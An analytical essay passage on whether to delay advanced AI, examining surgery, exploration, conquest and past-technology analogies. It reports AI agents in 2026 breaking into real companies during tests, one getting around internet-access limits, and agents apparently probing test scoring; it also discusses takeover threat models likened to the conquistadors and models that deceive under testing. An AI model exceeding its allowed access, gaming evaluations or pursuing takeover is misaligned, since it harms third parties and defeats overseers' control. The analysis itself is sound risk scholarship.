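Patients sometimes survive an operation in a state they consider worse than death. Miller fears such an outcome from a second stroke, which could leave him conscious and in pain but unable to move or speak. He thinks AI could do something comparable to everyone. In his example, designers reward an AI for making people happy, but it learns to make them smile instead, because the people it made happy in training were usually smiling. Once the AI has taken control, it wires everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile.

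The commenter cousin_it thought the most likely way to end up worse than dead was for powerful people to align AI with themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever. Others replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did every job better, and that a merely selfish ruler could keep everyone in comfort at trivial cost. But cousin_it thought the powerful also want to feel dominant, and would still want this when machines did all the work.

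Bostrom's calculations leave out fates worse than death. One reader suggested that he had set them aside as "arcane". Another retorted that they occur every day, and added that medicine able to keep people young for centuries could also be used to prolong their suffering.

Even a small chance of servitude can outweigh a large chance of a cure. Suppose servitude would last 1,400 years, and each year of it would be as bad as a year of good life is good. An immediate launch would then be better than none only if the chance of death plus twice the chance of servitude were less than 97%. If each year of servitude were ten times as bad, a 9% chance of it would rule out the launch even with no risk of death. Nobody has a sound estimate of that chance, but Bostrom's thresholds are not a suitable guide for anyone who shares cousin_it's fear, because he calculated them as if the worst outcome were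 worth zero.

A misaligned AI might also spare people. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 50%, but such an AI would kill everyone in only one case in five. The probability of catastrophe is then 10%, and at 10% safety progress Bostrom's timing model favours launching at once.

However, that result assumes that the people who are spared also receive the long life. If a misaligned AI left them with the 40 years they would ordinarily have left, the best wait would be about 9 years, almost as long as if it killed everyone. For someone who hopes to live 1,400 years and counts only her own years, living another 40 is not much better than dying now. But the difference between survival and extinction is enormous for humanity, even if humanity no longer controls its own future.

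### Would a delay harm the dying?

If superintelligence would save lives, a government that delays it might be responsible for the deaths in the meantime. Two of Bostrom's commenters disagreed about this. One said that delay would gravely harm billions of people. This commenter imagined dying of cancer because someone had prevented the development of a cure, and compared a government that pauses AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. The other replied that failing to receive a benefit is not a harm. A patient can sue a factory whose pollution gave her cancer, this commenter argued, but not an agency that refused to fund research that might have cured her.

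The gunman is a poor comparison for a pause on AI, because he stops an operation that endangers only the patient. A pause is more like a guard keeping the surgeon out because the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, including healthy visitors. The guard would not wrong the patient, even if she died as a result. She would still have a strong claim to every other treatment the hospital could offer, and a government that paused AI would likewise have a stronger duty to fund medical research.

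How much risk a launch may impose also depends on whether harming people is worse than failing to help them. Bostrom's formula gives equal weight to a year of life that the launch destroys and a year that it adds. If the destroyed year counted ten times as heavily, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 77%, and if it counted a hundred times as heavily, to 25%. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill some people to lengthen others' lives would reject the launch at any serious risk, unless the people who might be killed had agreed to it.

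The commenter who defended acceleration admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low. His position is therefore closer to that of the sceptics, who have little need of the surgery analogy.

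## Were voyages of exploration prudent, and does AI resemble one?

The argument from exploration starts with the achievements of the great voyages. Vasco da Gama opened a sea route from Europe to India, Columbus connected Europe with the Americas, and Magellan's expedition sailed around the world. These captains knew little about what lay ahead, and many of their men died. A society that demanded safety first would never have sent them, and it would never have learned to make such voyages safe, because people mostly discover the dangers of sailing by sailing. On this view, advanced AI is similar because nobody can identify its dangers before developing it.

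Most writers who compare AI to exploration do so only in passing. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for example, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) professes belief in "exploring and claiming the technological frontier" and in "bringing home the spoils", but he doesn't discuss how many explorers died. His argument against slowing AI is closer to the surgery argument, because it appeals to deaths that AI could have prevented. Bostrom takes his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", from seafaring, but he bases his argument on the analogy of a surgery patient.

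Ming China is the usual example of a society that gave up exploration. Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led huge fleets as far as East Africa, and then the voyages ended. Statement's *A look back* blames bureaucrats. Historians generally point to the expense and to quarrels at court, and Zheng He's crews had already made the journey several times. So although the case may show what a country loses by giving up exploration, it is a poor example of excessive fear.

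### How many came home?

Crew lists from the period are incomplete, so most of the numbers of men below are approximate.

| Expedition | Ships sent | Ships returned | Men sent | Men returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, 1492–93 | 3 | 2 | 90 | 50 |
| Da Gama, 1497–99 | 4 | 2 | 170 | 55 |
| Magellan, 1519–22 | 5 | 2 | 270 | 90 |
| Franklin, 1845 | 2 | 0 | 129 | 0 |

Only one of Magellan's ships, the *Victoria*, went round the world, and it reached Spain with 18 men. The other ship that returned had deserted near the tip of South America with about 55 aboard. The rest of the 90 survivors got home later, most after the Portuguese had imprisoned them. The table includes John Franklin's expedition, which was looking for a passage through the Canadian Arctic, because the other three are famous partly for having succeeded.

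A man who sailed with da Gama or Magellan therefore had about a one in three chance of coming home. By the patient's formula, a two in three risk of death is worth taking only if success makes the rest of one's life at least three times as valuable. An officer who hoped for a title and a fortune might have thought it would. The voyage was a terrible bet for a ship's boy on ordinary wages, unless his prospects on land were very bad.

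### Why a backer could be prudent

The Spanish crown paid about three-quarters of the cost of Magellan's expedition, and the merchant Cristóbal de Haro paid most of the rest. The expedition lost three of its five ships and two-thirds of its men, but it came close to breaking even because the cloves aboard the *Victoria* sold for roughly what all five ships had cost.

A voyage's backer risked his money but not his life, and he could divide the money among several ships. Suppose he has 100 coins, and each ship has a one in three chance of bringing back 4.5 times the money put into it and otherwise brings back nothing. On average he gets back 150 coins. If he puts everything into one ship, he has a two in three chance of losing it all. If he puts 10 coins into each of ten ships, his chance of losing it all falls to (2/3)^10, or less than 2%, and he has a 70% chance of making a profit.

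The early English East India Company let investors spread their money across voyages by subscribing to each one separately. Its fourth voyage, in 1608, lost both ships, while the third and fifth made large profits. Spreading the money works less well when the same event can sink several ships. In 1500, one storm destroyed four of the thirteen ships that Pedro Álvares Cabral was leading to India.

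The backer also needs to keep some money in reserve. If he put his whole fortune into one ship after another, his expected wealth would grow by half with each voyage and reach 58 times its starting value after ten. But he would have only a 1 in 59,049 chance of having any money left. The average is high only because in that one case he would have about 3.4 million times his starting wealth.

Backers also benefited from earlier voyages, including failed ones. Portuguese captains passed Cape Bojador, on the coast of the Sahara, in 1434, rounded the Cape of Good Hope in 1488 and reached India under Vasco da Gama in 1498. Over those 64 years they brought home the knowledge of winds, currents and coasts that da Gama relied on. They explored in fairly short steps, and most of their ships could turn back, which weakens the claim that a cautious society would not have explored. Some lessons took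 much longer to learn. Scurvy killed many of da Gama's men, but the Royal Navy didn't issue lemon juice routinely until 1795.

People facing a new kind of risk may have no earlier disasters to learn from. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, says they should then listen to the experts who warn them, and gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of what happens when they don't. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

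NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights. It could learn that the engineers were roughly right, and redesign the seals after the first disaster, because it had other shuttles and people to fly them.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. With eight billion people at stake, that risk would still mean 800 expected deaths. The limit doesn't account for how much good the AI might do, so Bostrom's patient would have no reason to accept that limit. But Price's point about trial and error holds however large the benefit is.

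### Columbus was wrong and lucky

Columbus's voyage shows why a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision. In Wood's (2018) account, *Christopher Columbus and the surprising future of AI*, Columbus put the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan at about 3,700 km. The accepted figure was closer to 20,000 km, and Eratosthenes had worked out the size of the Earth in the third century BC. Columbus had confused Arabic miles with Roman ones, thought that Europe and Asia stretched much further round the globe than they do, and trusted a map that showed a mythical island. Scholars at several courts advised against the voyage because Japan was too far away, and they were right. He found land after five weeks only because a continent that none of them knew about was in the way.

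At Columbus's speed, 20,000 km would have taken about four months. Magellan's men later spent more than three months crossing the Pacific. Antonio Pigafetta, who was aboard, wrote that they ate leather from the rigging and that 19 men died. Columbus would probably have turned back before conditions became that bad, since his frightened crew were already pressing him to do so a few days before they saw land.

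Columbus's voyage has to be judged by what people knew beforehand, and it was a much better risk for the Spanish king and queen than for the crew. The monarchs were risking the cost of three small ships, and they feared that Portugal would reach the riches of Asia first. Suppose they thought Columbus had only a 1 in 50 chance of finding anything useful, but that it would be worth 100 times the cost. They could then have believed everything their scholars told them and still been right to pay, even if he had drowned.

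Wood himself uses the story for a different purpose, to answer people who think that AGI is many decades away. He says they may well be right that current methods won't lead to AGI, but researchers could still come across an unexpected kind of AI on the way. This is a good reason to be humble about forecasts, but not to accept more danger, because an unforeseen discovery could just as easily be harmful as valuable. Wood also notes a difference that weakens the comparison. An unexpected AI could help to find the next one, perhaps within months or even hours. People would then have much less time to learn from each discovery than the Portuguese had between capes.

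### The same history from the shore

People disagree about whether Columbus's voyage turned out well. Wood lists genocide, the slave trade and mass deaths from European diseases among its consequences. The people who suffered most had no part in the decision and no share in the profits. Some writers who fear AI therefore compare humanity to the people who were living in the Americas when the ships arrived.

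Miller, the economist who is hoping for a safer treatment after his stroke, points out that Spanish guns and steel could have made the Aztec empire stronger if Hernán Cortés and his men had shared the Aztecs' religion and accepted their king as the rightful ruler. Instead, they destroyed the empire. Miller thinks that by developing AI without making sure it shares our values, we are "effectively building our own conquistadors".

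In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to ask how large an advantage an AI would need to take over the world. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses (600 men and 16 horses according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook). Two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people that he had known almost nothing about. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, despite a nearby army of about 40,000 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

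Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons, and perhaps without any new physical technology.

The obvious objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as Spanish arms and tactics for the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521. When a reader raised this, Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox arrived, that it also struck his native allies, and that disease didn't help Afonso. These are fair points, but Afonso wanted only ports, so his case is weaker evidence that a small force can take over a whole society.

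Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, saying that the conquistadors had few failures. Some of their expeditions did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that Cuba's governor sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian and that his examples prove nothing about AI.

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so roughly 99% of his soldiers were local people. This makes the military feat less astonishing, but it fits the AI scenario Kokotajlo has in mind, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge. Similarly, the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them.

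The two readings of this history differ in these ways:

| | Humanity on the ship | Humanity on the shore |
|---|---|---|
| AI is | The ship, or the land ahead | The newcomers |
| AI's aims | Those of its users | Its own |
| Source of the benefit | New knowledge and wealth | Help from the newcomers, if they are friendly |
| What goes wrong | The voyage fails | The voyage succeeds |

Andreessen casts humans as the conquerors. "We are not victims, we are conquerors," he writes, and "All the machines work for us." If that stays true of far more capable machines, the conquest of Mexico has little bearing on AI except as a warning about the machines' owners. An accelerationist who thinks catastrophe is likely can't so easily assume that humans will be the conquerors. Most of the estimated risk usually comes from the possibility that a superintelligence will pursue its own aims, and anyone who takes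 that possibility seriously has put humanity at least partly in the position of the conquered.

The conquest is an imperfect model of AI. AI developers build their systems and can train them, test them in confinement or decide never to create them, although they may do these things badly. The Aztecs had no such control over the Spanish. Cortés also did not exterminate the Aztecs, partly because the Spanish wanted people to work for them, so the conquest is better evidence that humanity could lose control than that everyone would die. But a superintelligence that could do all the work itself would not have that reason to keep people alive.

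### A voyage with everyone aboard

A superintelligence that might kill everyone is like a ship with all of humanity aboard. Its backers' losses aren't limited, because everything they have is on the ship. Sharing the risk among eight billion passengers doesn't reduce it for any of them, since they all live or die together. If the ship sinks, nobody will be left to build a better one. The possible gain is still a reason to go, as it was for a man who put his whole fortune into one ship, but he could hope to earn more money if he lost it.

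Some of the backers' other reasons would apply to AI if it developed in stages, with each system only a little more powerful than the last and any failure small enough to survive. But in that case the history of exploration favours short voyages and captains who are willing to turn back, which is much of what cautious people are asking for. Even this might not be enough, because experience with weaker systems may reveal little about the first one that could take control. Sailors could not have learned what crossing the Pacific was like from a century of sailing along the coast.

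Unlike the Spanish crown, the AI companies' investors would share the physical danger, so they have more reason to be careful. They would also receive more of the profits than the other people at risk, most of whom never agreed to take part.

A passenger who cares only about her own life is in the sailor's position, not the backer's, because she has one life and cannot divide it among ten ships. She faces the same questions as the heart patient, and the courage of explorers does not help her answer them.

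## What follows from feared technologies that turned out well?

In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay on the website of his venture-capital firm, a16z, to reassure people who fear AI. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, with people convinced that it would destroy society or the world. LeCun gave older examples in a public debate in Toronto that month: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and critics of the railways said passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 km/h.

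The argument is that people have usually overestimated the danger of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the danger of AI.

Andreessen admits that many new technologies have done harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He dismisses the fear of extinction mainly because he thinks it rests on a "category error". He says AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asks what evidence could show that the fear was wrong.

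Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scare stories that Andreessen cites, compares Yudkowsky to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famines for the 1970s, and asks how long the world must survive before Yudkowsky admits his mistake. But Ehrlich's dates have passed, whereas Yudkowsky predicts what will happen once somebody builds a superintelligence. Until then, another year of survival is little evidence for or against his prediction.

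According to Fortune (2023), LeCun also compared asking how to make AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, and said that if an AI turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. In Raskin's analogy, a passenger is about to board a finished plane that its own engineers distrust, while LeCun expects the engineers to fix the faults before anyone boards. They disagree about whether AI companies will do this and whether tests can find the faults.

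### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make better use of history. They argue that powerful technologies spread slowly and that people learn to control them along the way, without claiming that past fears were silly. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it.

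Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around them. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that had done well in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of the cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn from crashes.

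Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness protects people from a disobedient AI as well as a defective one, because people won't trust an AI with important tasks until it has done well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. Safety is also good for business. Waymo was more careful with its self-driving cars than Cruise or Uber and has outlasted both of their programmes. Where companies did compete by cutting corners, as with steamboats and meatpacking, regulators eventually stopped them.

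Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do serious harm, for instance by increasing inequality and helping governments spy on people. But they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

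A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. Until the measurements came in, 2% was the right figure to act on. If humanity had been about to do something that might bring the asteroid down, it would have been sensible to wait for the measurements first.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI may not be much like earlier technologies, even if its effects arrive gradually. Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that can't act until people adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something close to this in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of an AI that acts against its developers' wishes.

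Narayanan doesn't expect faster research to change the usual patterns. In an interview with O'Reilly, he said that even an AI able to keep improving itself would follow them, and that safety doesn't require a pause.

### The technologies missing from the list

LeCun's list suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing a conclusion from successes while leaving out failures. Writing, printing and railways are on the list because they turned out well. Those who warned against filling passenger airships with hydrogen were right, so people who make this argument don't mention airships.

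A fairer sample would include technologies like these:

| Technology | First serious warnings | Period of wide use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Late 19th century to today, in some countries | More than 200,000 deaths a year from exposure at work, according to the World Health Organization |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1923–2021 | Brain damage in children, heart disease in adults |
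| CFCs | 1974 | About 1930 to 2010 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Thalidomide | About 1960 | 1957–61, as a sedative | More than 10,000 babies with severe malformations |

People ignored good warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol for decades. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, after workers making the additive had died. In 2022 McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

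The chemist Thomas Midgley introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for poisonous gases in refrigerators. Nobody suspected that they could destroy ozone until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out more than 40 years later, in 1974.

Thalidomide is a strong example of caution preventing harm. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the American government, repeatedly refused to approve it because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was poor. The United States had 17 known cases of birth defects caused by the drug, while West Germany had thousands.

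Neither these examples nor LeCun's are a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarms come true. They do show that people have feared some technologies too much and others too little. Andreessen could fairly reply that cars and refrigerators still did far more good than harm, and that people eventually dealt with the lead and the CFCs. If the question is whether AI will be useful overall, assuming everyone survives it, his reading of history is quite persuasive.

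### The price of refusing

Refusing a technology can also kill people, and nuclear power is probably the best example. Coal and gas plants pollute the air, so each reactor that replaces one saves lives. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Other estimates are higher, but still far below 1.84 million.

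Many countries nevertheless stopped building reactors. In 2017 Peter Lang calculated that if nuclear power had kept growing as it did in its early years, it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths, though nobody knows whether such rapid growth could have lasted. Germany is a more direct test because it closed working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly through air pollution.

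A loss of 9.5 million lives equals the expected deaths from a 0.12% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today. If the probability of catastrophe is well below that, refusing AI could easily be the same kind of mistake as refusing nuclear power. At Raskin's 10%, the expected deaths are 800 million, and AI would have to do much more good than nuclear power to make up for them. It might if it ended ageing, but that is the surgery argument, which the history of nuclear power doesn't strengthen.

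Accidents did much to turn people against nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that because the harm was local, it provoked a backlash that severely limited the technology in many countries. Accelerationists therefore have their own reason to want early AI systems to be safe.

Restrictions can also take away freedom. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, pressed for secret access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They fear that limits on AI would have to keep growing, because competitors can match the leading systems within months. They would rather focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

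That is a serious objection to badly designed rules. But extinction would be permanent, whereas the government could reverse its mistake about encryption, and countries that rejected nuclear power can still build reactors. Neither change would help the people who had already suffered from the delay.

### How much a clean record can show

No technology has killed everyone so far. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating a chance from a record like this. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is

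(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After 100 technologies and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/102, or about 1%. It would fall to one in a million only after nearly a million technologies without an extinction.

The rule is crude because it assumes that every chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. Few people would have given the invention of writing an even chance of ending humanity. Someone who starts out more confident of survival will end up with a figure below 1%, but the extra confidence comes from what they know about writing, not from the record. The record alone is weak evidence whatever one assumes at the start. If every new technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them.

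Most of the 100 probably shouldn't count, since printing presses and trains could not have killed everyone. If only five technologies could have, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7 chance, or 14%, that the next one will. So the answer depends mostly on which past technologies resemble AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. They can still use history to predict how quickly AI will spread, but on their own view it can't show that the risk of extinction is small.

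In Binder's model, humanity should wait even at a 1% risk if safety work is cutting that risk by 10% a year.

The record also could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of any disaster that would have left no observers.

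*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a version with round numbers, intelligent life could evolve on 1,000 planets. A catastrophe strikes 500 of them and prevents intelligent life on 450 of those. That leaves observers on 500 untouched planets and 50 damaged ones. Observers on only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9%, will find a catastrophe in their past, although each planet had a 50% chance of one. If the catastrophe always prevented intelligent life, no observers would find one in their past, however common it was.

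In "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this biases our estimates. He has a good case. If each of 100 technologies had carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving them all, so our survival seems to be evidence that the risks were lower. But the dispute makes little difference to the argument about AI, because Laplace's 1% is already based on giving the record full weight. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the record should count for less than that.

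Smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, so the selection effect doesn't hide them. The histories of lead and asbestos are therefore better evidence about technology than our survival is.

### Checking whether an experiment could end the world

Scientists can sometimes calculate a danger instead of relying on a track record. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

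Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a report the following year. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were always larger, so any reaction would die out. But they recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

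The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

The same laboratory, Los Alamos, soon got a different calculation badly wrong. Its designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 when it exploded in March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which produced most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

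Particle colliders have raised similar fears. Max Tegmark and Bostrom list three in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, a particle that turned all ordinary matter into "strange" matter, or a new state of empty space that spread at the speed of light. The usual answer is that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

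In 1999 physicists used a version of this answer to put the risk of strange matter from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, at less than two in a billion per year. But Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weak evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. They used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that the collider had by then been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

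For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

1. A tiny black hole should evaporate at once.
2. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the black holes that cosmic rays make, and it has survived them.
3. If it lost its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

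They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 1 in 10^40.

Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

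Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious error and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The full risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of error, since by one estimate journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received close scrutiny. The strange-matter estimate needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the calculation.

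Ord and colleagues therefore thought that the safety report for the Geneva collider should not be treated as conclusive. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given a wrong report would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument that it was. The collider started up anyway and has caused no disaster, though again nobody would be alive to report one.

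The same formula applies to Andreessen's claim that AI cannot have goals. Suppose he is 95% sure of his argument, and would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong. Then he should put the overall risk at 0.5% or more, even if there would be no risk were the argument sound. The correction matters less to people who already think the risk is high, since a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. No one has a calculation for AI like the one for nitrogen, because there is no established theory of what a superintelligence would do.

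In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard argues that counting extinction as infinitely bad would rule out every innovation. Any innovation might have some unimagined catastrophic result, and even the slightest chance of extinction would outweigh all its benefits. He would have asked physicists for more calculations on black holes, but he wouldn't have cancelled the collider just because the risk wasn't zero.

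Howard is right about infinite losses, but the thresholds in this debate don't depend on them. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two chances cancel out. AI is different because many of the people who build it can describe how it might kill everyone. Price adds that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Howard was also wrong to claim, soon after a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, that nobody was trying to build a general AI. DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly pursuing one at the time.

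### Can people learn from AI's mistakes?

In a note on LeCun's remarks about airliners, TIME pointed out that aviation became safe through trial and error. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's body in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked. Engineers then learned to design against this kind of metal fatigue.

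People can correct a harmful technology if they survive the failure, notice it and find the cause in time to change course. They were lucky with CFCs. Paul Crutzen said in his Nobel lecture that manufacturers might have used bromine instead of chlorine, which would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole in every region and every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

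An AI system might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The test on the Comet didn't have this weakness, because metal cracks in a water tank just as it does in flight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, because developers can look inside a system, use other AI to detect deception and strengthen whatever the system might attack.

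Those are good defences against a system no more capable than the people and machines checking it. The fear is about far more capable systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever greatly outdo people using AI. Their confidence that people can learn from mistakes therefore depends on a forecast about AI's abilities as much as on history.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems while being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

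Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can take some comfort from this. The damage was limited, the companies published what happened, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The causes included familiar security failures, such as poor isolation, that engineers already know how to fix.

But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and these agents did their damage during tests. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out. In September, after OpenAI tightened its controls, another of its agents got around limits on internet access during training.

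The cautious side has the stronger argument here, because developers can no longer assume that a system is harmless before they release it. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, since breaking into a company falls far short of taking over the world. They do weaken Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, whether or not they wanted anything in the way an animal does.

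## How should one choose between competing analogies?

Nearly everyone agrees that a passenger should refuse a plane with a 10% chance of crashing and that a dying patient should accept an operation with a 10% chance of killing her. So neither judgement can settle the argument about AI until someone shows which case AI resembles in the ways that matter.

### What makes an analogy work

Counting likenesses is a poor way to choose between analogies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it fails because there is no fixed list of properties to count, and people don't choose which ones to list at random. Advocates of an analogy pick out likenesses, while critics pick out differences. This selection undermines the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, they have a 90% chance of sharing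 any further one. A plane and an AI model are both expensive machines that engineers built and companies sell, but none of these likenesses is a reason to refuse to fly.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested writing an analogy as a table, with the familiar case in the left column, the new case in the right, and similar features side by side. She thought the connections down the left column mattered just as much as the similarities, because they link the shared features to the conclusion. She required those links to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the new case lacked something essential to them. Paul Bartha relaxed her conditions in 2010, since good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. He requires a clear account of how the shared features lead to the conclusion in the familiar case, and he rejects an analogy if a known difference would break that link in the new one.

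A closer likeness can even make an analogy worse. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there now.

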